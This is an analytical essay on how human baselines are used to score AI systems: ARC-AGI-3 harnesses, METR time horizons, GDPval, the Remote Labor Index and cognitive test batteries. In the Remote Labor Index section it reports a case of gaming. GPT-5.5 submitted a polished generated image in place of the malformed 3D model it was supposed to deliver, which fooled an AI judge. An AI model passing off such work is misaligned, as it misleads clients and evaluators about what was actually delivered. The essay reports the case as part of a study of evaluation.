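The foundation chose a bare harness because developers who can write any software around a model can put their own understanding of the games into it, and the score then partly measures the developers' intelligence. To demonstrate the extreme case, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

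Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at only three public environments. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but it scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that harnesses engineered for some environments don't reliably help on others. The model could evidently read the grids well enough to play tr87, so an inability to read them doesn't explain its low score.

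Later harnesses were more general. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, a second chance the human testers did not have. The games were also public, so the developers could study them in advance.

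Chollet, quoted by Noqta, rejected harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The adapter in the Astra test counts as a general setting, and the foundation now publishes both results with clear labels.

The labels matter because the two figures are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9%, which was achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was not. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

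Astra's results also suggest that the standard harness was testing something other than the ability to work out a game. With that harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, which let the model keep what it had learned, additional reasoning made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, as TNW reports, and 98.4% at medium effort.

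### The same conditions for a person and a model

The foundation's policy is to test people and AI with exactly the same procedure, so that no test-taker has more information than another. Both see the available actions, and neither is told the goal. Beyond that, it is hard to define what counts as the same procedure.

Human testers kept their memories throughout the test, so one who discovered on level 2 that a red block opens a door still knew it on level 3, and remembered why. The standard harness limits a model to the notes it writes for itself, like a person who forgets everything between moves and relies on a diary. That may be fair for comparing models with one another, since they all face the same limit, but the adapter is a closer match to the conditions under which people were tested.

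People also saw each puzzle as a picture, while the models received it as text. After the launch, one critic suggested that the testers would have scored 0% too if they had been given the text. Chollet jokingly offered to restrict the test to robots that came to the centre and used the keyboard and screen. His reply was reasonable, because any interface will suit either people or models better, and having a person read thousands of numbers is no more natural a comparison than having a language model operate a mouse.

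A person had at most 30 minutes, while a model could think for any length of time between moves without penalty, because only actions count. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. A tester cost roughly $17 per attempt, including the fee and the average bonus. Astra was more efficient in its use of actions than the median human but cost about 20 times as much.

The largest difference between the human testers and the models is their experience before the test. Chollet's 2019 definition compares skill with the experience behind it, but ARC-AGI-3 starts counting actions only when the first game begins. Keeping most environments private ensures that a model hasn't played those games, but its developer may have trained it on thousands of others. The human testers also brought earlier experience, as the Atari tester did. Nobody has found a common unit for the two kinds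 of experience, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns a new game given all its past experience, which is narrower than what Chollet defined.

### After the baseline

When the foundation published the human results, it wrote that AGI arrives when a system can learn like a human, and that the human data were the "receipt" proving this had not yet happened. OpenAI treated Astra's 99.9% as the start of the AGI era. The foundation called the result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models could do, but said it was not claiming AGI. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

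ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though its position could look like a change of standard. The logic is also sound, because the definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can. One kind of game that people learn and a model doesn't is therefore enough to show that the model falls short, but success on 135 games of one kind can't show that it meets the definition. The low scores of early 2026 were good evidence against AGI, at least to the extent that the harness hadn't caused them, and the high scores at the end of the year only remove that evidence.

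The foundation also gave more specific reasons. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few situations outside games have these properties. The benchmark also contains nothing that takes a person more than half an hour to learn, whereas nursing or carpentry takes years.

ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the foundation calls the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, the foundation was also considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and the ability to improve themselves. A human baseline for such tasks will be harder to collect. Members of the public could learn a small game in eight minutes, but few people produce a new idea on demand in a 90-minute session,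 and someone would have to judge whether the idea was new.

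## Human working time as a scale of task difficulty

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses human baselines to measure how difficult tasks are, rather than to set a score for a machine to beat, as in the comparisons so far. It times skilled professionals on each task and treats longer tasks as harder. It then works out how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI model fails half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 4 minutes. By November 2026, the best models had reached about a working week.

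No point on this scale counts as human level, because human working time is only the unit of measurement. The scale is still useful because METR can add longer tasks when models have mastered the existing ones, and readers who have never seen the test can understand an hour of work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures how long tasks take people. The term misleads many people into thinking that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

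### Timing the professionals

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact, through writing a function or training a classifier, to projects that take a person up to 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

The people are contractors who work in those three fields. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt each task.

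The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts as one step, because a time twice as long as usual cancels out one half as long.

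Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

The scale also depends on whose work is timed. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, and estimates that different conventions for the human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. The contractors also start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer or new employee would. A task that METR rates at two hours would often take someone who already knew the project much less time.

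### From success rates to a horizon

A model attempts each task several times, typically eight according to a note on the statistics by METR (2026). METR then fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

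The left side of the formula is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). An 80% chance means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Suppose that β is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration. Then α must be 0.6 × log₂(137), or about 4.26, and the curve gives these predictions:

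| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 41 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 28 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that even the 80% figures are wrong by a factor of about ten.

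A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. A model's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Human time evidently misses much of what makes a task easy or hard for a particular model, and if GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, the user can't count on a second attempt to succeed.

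METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how many months the longest horizons take to double.

### Counting the people who failed

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, saying that the contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. But some of them presumably failed because they found the task too hard and would have needed longer. If so, leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours, or 35% more.

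In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. How much of this correction is right depends on why people gave up. If failures usually mean that the task needed more time, METR has been understating what models can do.

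The other errors could make the horizons too long or too short. Each task time came from only a few people, and allowing for this widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anything from about two hours to more than eleven.

The doubling time is much more secure, since it moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR recorded, every horizon rises by 40%, and the time between one horizon and another twice as long stays the same. Only a percentage error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible source of such an error, which the public data can't rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Their speed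 would make the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical contractor, and the chart would understate the growth.

Human failures could also supply the comparison that METR's scale lacks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with how often people succeed at tasks of each length, instead of using a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. It roughly estimates that models will reach human-level horizons by this standard in 2026 or 2027. METR has given these human success rates little prominence because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That caution seems right, because people who gave up when there was little reward for finishing might have been able to do the task, so outperforming them is weak evidence that a model matches human ability.

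### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

ErnestScribbler questioned the human times but kept METR's formula. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took the human times as given and questioned the formula, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

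In October 2026, they tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve *f*, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

All the models share the same β and the same *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. The shape of *f* is estimated from the data. The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For tasks in that interval, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

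Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. For the same reason, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian used it to predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their curve was more accurate than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. The gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from GPT-4's era. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the formulas give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch distorts the early part of the chart more than the recent part.

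Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of α, the models' underlying ability. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizon estimates. METR's chart is therefore a very good record of how able models are at this set of tasks, but its conversion of that ability into minutes and hours is less exact. The finding of exponential growth still holds, because release dates are not used to estimate the horizons.

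### The update of November 2026

METR had been running out of difficult tasks since the start of the year. In January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the enlarged task suite, and the new estimates were generally within the confidence intervals of the old ones (METR, 2026). By February, that suite was nearly saturated too, according to a METR progress report (METR, 2026).

Saturation made the estimates very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

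METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

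| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The old and new figures are reasonably consistent. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 12 × 2^(7/3.6), or about 46 hours, seven months later in September. Growth has also been faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

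The main weakness of the new figures is that most human times in the suite are estimates, as Faisal reports. An error confined to the long tasks can change the doubling time. Going from 12 to 40 hours in seven months means doubling every 4.0 months. If the estimates for long tasks were 50% too high, the 40-hour figure would really be about 27 hours, and the doubling time between those two points would be 6.1 months. A trend fitted to many models over several years would move less, but the latest part of it now depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long work would take.

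Projecting the trend forward is even riskier. Moss fitted four differently shaped curves to METR's earlier data and found that they fit equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### Work that a program can't mark

The new judgement tasks have no automatic test of success. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also quotes METR's milder rating that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's wording is the better guide, and it puts the best designs at the edge of acceptable, even if none was ready to use.

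In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

For these tasks METR has returned to the usual comparison, in which people set a standard and a model either meets it or doesn't. The results therefore don't fit obviously on a scale of hours. There are also few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study and especially to quantify. So the time horizon may keep rising steeply while progress on judgement goes largely unmeasured.

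### A week on the scale and a week at work

A model's time horizon applies only to the kind of task METR measures, so a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person a week. Abilities vary greatly between fields, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, which take a person far less time than a week of programming.

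In some fields, human time may not measure difficulty for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and model success on questions about videos. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. One could still calculate a model's 50% horizon in such fields, but knowing how long a task takes a person would hardly help predict whether the model could do it.

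A week of real work is also rarely one self-contained task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. But they still come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

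The difference can be large, judging by figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's data. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The projections were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

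The gap is probably real, but those ratios are weak evidence of its size. Naam inferred the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using horizons METR had measured for them. He also used the 80% level, where Moss thinks METR's figures are least reliable. Familiarity with the work could explain some of the gap too. If the internal figures refer to employees who know their own projects, a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors several hours. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so the difficulty isn't confined to Naam's calculation.

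### What it costs to time a week

METR could replace many of the estimates in its new suite by paying people to do the tasks, but the cost grows in proportion to task length. If four people attempted each of 50 tasks at an illustrative $100 an hour, each hour of task length would add $20,000.

| Length of each task | Hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | $20,000 |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 8,000 | $800,000 |
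| 1 month (160 hours) | 32,000 | $3.2 million |

The week-long tasks alone would take about four years of one person's working time. The actual total would be higher, because some attempts would fail and METR would need extra ones to get four successful times. Higher pay might reduce the number of people who give up, but it would also raise the cost.

Using fewer people saves money but makes the estimates less accurate. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 implies that one person's time on a task typically differs from the average person's by about that much. Averaging four people's times halves the error on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5. With one person per task, the week-long tasks would cost $200,000 instead of $800,000, but many of them could actually take the average person two days or two weeks.

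More funding can't remove the delay. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 while a group of people works through a three-month task, and writing the tasks and recruiting the people takes further time. Part of the suite may already be too easy for the latest models by the time its baseline is complete.

One way around the problem is to predict human times instead of measuring them. *BRIDGE (2026)* estimates the difficulty of tasks from the pattern of models' successes and failures, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already done. A new benchmark then needs no human study of its own. But the conversion depends on the link between difficulty and time, which nearly disappears for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Two tasks that are equally hard for models might take a person 3 minutes and 25 minutes. Nguyen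 and Fithian see no reason to assume that the link will hold for tasks longer than those in METR's 228-task suite, and it could nearly disappear again anywhere beyond 30 hours. Researchers couldn't detect this from predicted times, because the predictions assume that the link holds. They would have to time people doing the long tasks.

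## Professional work judged against human professionals

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition seems easy to check because it is about jobs rather than cognitive abilities or learning, and governments already count the workers in each occupation and record what they earn.

A human baseline for it would still be very hard to build. Researchers would need to list all the work that people pay for, sample tasks fairly from each part of it, and measure how well people do those tasks. They would have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each profession. A system that needs a professional to specify each task and check each result would also fail the "highly autonomous" condition, however good its work is.

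### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own attempt to sample such work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, the team picked the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to five per sector. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency.

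Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. The tasks take about seven hours on average to complete.

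That finished work is the human baseline, so one person represents the profession on each task. The same person evidently wrote the request and knew exactly what was wanted. A second professional would have had to work this out from the text, as the model does, and might have done slightly worse.

Other professionals from the same occupation see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. At launch, each model attempted each of the 220 published tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 judgements per model.

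Hiding the labels is meant to stop graders from marking work down because a machine produced it. It didn't work perfectly, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

### What a win-or-tie rate of 50% means

The main score is the share of comparisons in which a grader rates the model's work at least as good as the professional's. At launch in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes this as graders preferring Claude's work 47% of the time, but the figure includes ties.

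Because ties count in the model's favour, 50% is not equality. If *w*, *t* and *l* are the shares of wins, ties and losses, graders favour neither side when *w* = *l*, and the score is then

w + t = (1 + t) / 2

If 14% of comparisons are ties and the score counts both wins and ties, a model matches the professionals at 57%, where it wins 43% of comparisons and loses 43%. A model that scored 50% would win 36% and lose 50%, so the professionals would still be ahead.

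The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. Another group of experts reviewed cases in which GPT-5 had lost, and most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about one in 55 of its deliverables was catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues give no such figure for the professionals, so it is unclear whether people make such mistakes less often.

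Graders also often disagree. Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose one deliverable in each pair is better and each grader picks it 82% of the time, which would produce about 70% agreement. A model that was better on a quarter of the tasks would then win 34% of comparisons (0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18), and one that was better on every task would win only 82%.

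Nor does the score translate directly into time saved. The published tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 about four and a half, which makes the model 90 times faster. But a professional needs about 109 minutes to check the result, and has to do the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5's score of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

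or 11% less than working without the model. With GPT-4o, which scored 12.5%, trying the model first took longer than not using it at all.

### The latest scores and the missing one

Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. Argus Report gives 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March. The latest published score appears to be GPT-5.5's 84.9%, which *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a record.

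When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it presented the model as the start of the AGI era but gave no score for GDPval, the test that most directly addresses the company's own definition of AGI. The table of results for professional work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes AutomationBench, BenchCAD and the company's internal design tasks.

Saturation is a plausible reason, because if graders disagree as much as they did in 2025, 84.9% may already be close to the highest score any model could get. Artificial Analysis still uses a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA in the index that ranks Astra. But Brand and Burnham explain that its AI judge compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether a model does better than a professional.

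### Whole projects for a paying client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept an AI system's work on a whole freelance project. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who had already completed them. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the work was worth $143,991 in total.

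Each project includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators decide whether the AI system's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes.

In October 2025, the best system was an AI agent called Manus, which succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded on four. Manus succeeded mostly on cheap projects, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value of all the projects. Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found that 35.7% of the deliverables were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and that 17.6% had corrupted files.

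Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements are reliable. When almost all projects fail, evaluators agree most of the time even if they disagree about the better ones. Two people who each independently accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

By July 2026, scores were much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase probably comes from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. The July results predate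 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and AI judges could not reliably operate the software.

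### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most comparisons on GDPval but failed more than nine in ten projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them from experience | Mostly projects that freelancers had sold |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
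| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The scoring rules probably explain little of this gap, because both tests count work that is at least as good as the professional's. The evidence that task length explains it is mixed. Models score lower on longer GDPval tasks, but in the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall on tasks that took humans longer, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon like METR's would fit the results poorly.

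Windfall Trust suggests that freelance briefs are less detailed than GDPval's requests. The difference may matter for some projects, but Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files were sufficient, and Brand and Burnham found that both GDPval and the freelance test supply all the necessary information.

The most convincing explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and so contains far more visual and audio work. A system has to look at its own animation or floor plan and find the faults before it can correct them, and the 2026 vision tests suggest that models are still unreliable at this. Even the early systems had some success with written reports, logos, sound editing and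 interactive charts.

GPT-5.5's two scores are therefore compatible. The first is more useful to someone who needs a market report, and the second to someone who needs an animated advertisement. Neither shows how well the model does remote work in general.

### Research judged by researchers

AI companies are especially interested in whether AI can do AI research, because it could then speed up its own development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

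These figures work much like human-normalised scores, with no improvement at 0% and the human method at 100%. But 100% is a demanding standard, because the baseline is a method that succeeded and leaves out researchers who tried to improve training and failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have scored well below 100%. The baseline also becomes less useful once models know about the human method, as two newer models did when they scored higher without fully solving the task.

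In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected the research in both cases.

The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have looked up the answers, and the graders knew the questions unusually well. But the graders would have recognized their own work, so the comparison was not blinded like GDPval's, and they may have been harder on approaches that differed from theirs. It is also unknown whether another team of researchers would have satisfied them after six days. The experiment is good evidence that the agents couldn't replace these researchers on these questions, but two papers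 are too few to say much about AI research as a whole.

### Tasks and jobs

Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research. Most jobs similarly include some tasks that are much easier to test than others. GDPval's 220 published tasks involve 26 of the 41 general work activities in a US government database (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 more specific occupational tasks (14%).

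The tests leave out most work that doesn't start with a clear written brief. GDPval's requests usually explain what to produce and often where to find the data. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham describe another test, APEX-Agents, which hides the relevant documents among unrelated files. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take people only about two hours. The test may be difficult partly because its designers revised tasks to make them harder for models.

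Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude physical work and work that depends on other people, such as tutoring or managing a team. An occupation qualified for GDPval if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so up to 40% of the work in a sampled job may be outside the test. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Neither test gives a system responsibility for a client or a budget over several months, long enough for early mistakes to cause problems later. To build a human baseline for such work, researchers would have to follow professionals for just as long.

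Even a complete set of task scores wouldn't show how well a system can do a job. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a system gets each step right 85% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete all ten steps only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Windfall Trust summarises a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell, who expects automation to have a large effect only once machines can do most of the tasks in a sequence.

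Jobs also change when AI does part of them. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time delegating work to AI and checking the results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects with known dates are from the five years before its release, so a system could complete all of them and still be unable to do much of what clients now want.

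Supporters of these tests can reply, with good reason, that even an incomplete sample of paid work is closer to what people care about than a set of puzzles. A client who needs an accurate floor plan doesn't need to know whether the system that drew it has the same underlying abilities as an architect. The objection by Sühr and colleagues to giving AI human intelligence tests therefore has much less force here. Brand and Burnham also expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, though more for AI as an assistant than as a replacement for workers.

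Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all current remote work, without overfitting to it, would probably have many of the general skills that let people learn new jobs. That is plausible, but the argument applies only to a system that can do all remote work, and their test covers only 240 projects. They acknowledge that a system with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the kinds of work the test leaves out.

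## Test batteries modelled on human cognition

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index sample paid work. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 instead try to rate AI systems on each of several cognitive abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention. They are the most direct attempts so far to compare machines with people on general capability. But none of the three papers reports giving a complete battery of tests to a group of people, so human performance in each comparison is still at least partly assumed.

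### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. To identify the abilities behind this pattern, psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. For instance, if people who are good at completing number series are also good at picture puzzles, both tests probably draw on the same ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

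Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, organises the results of about a century of such work into three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed, and at the bottom are dozens of narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a detail. According to Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the theory over the past three decades.

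An IQ test can be fairly short because these abilities are correlated in people, so a good result on a dozen subtests is evidence about many untested abilities. That inference may fail for AI systems, which learn differently, so a battery for AI has to test each ability separately. An IQ score also depends on a norm group, the sample of people whose results define the average. The first of the three projects used CHC's list of abilities but did not test a norm group.

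### Ten domains and a score out of 100

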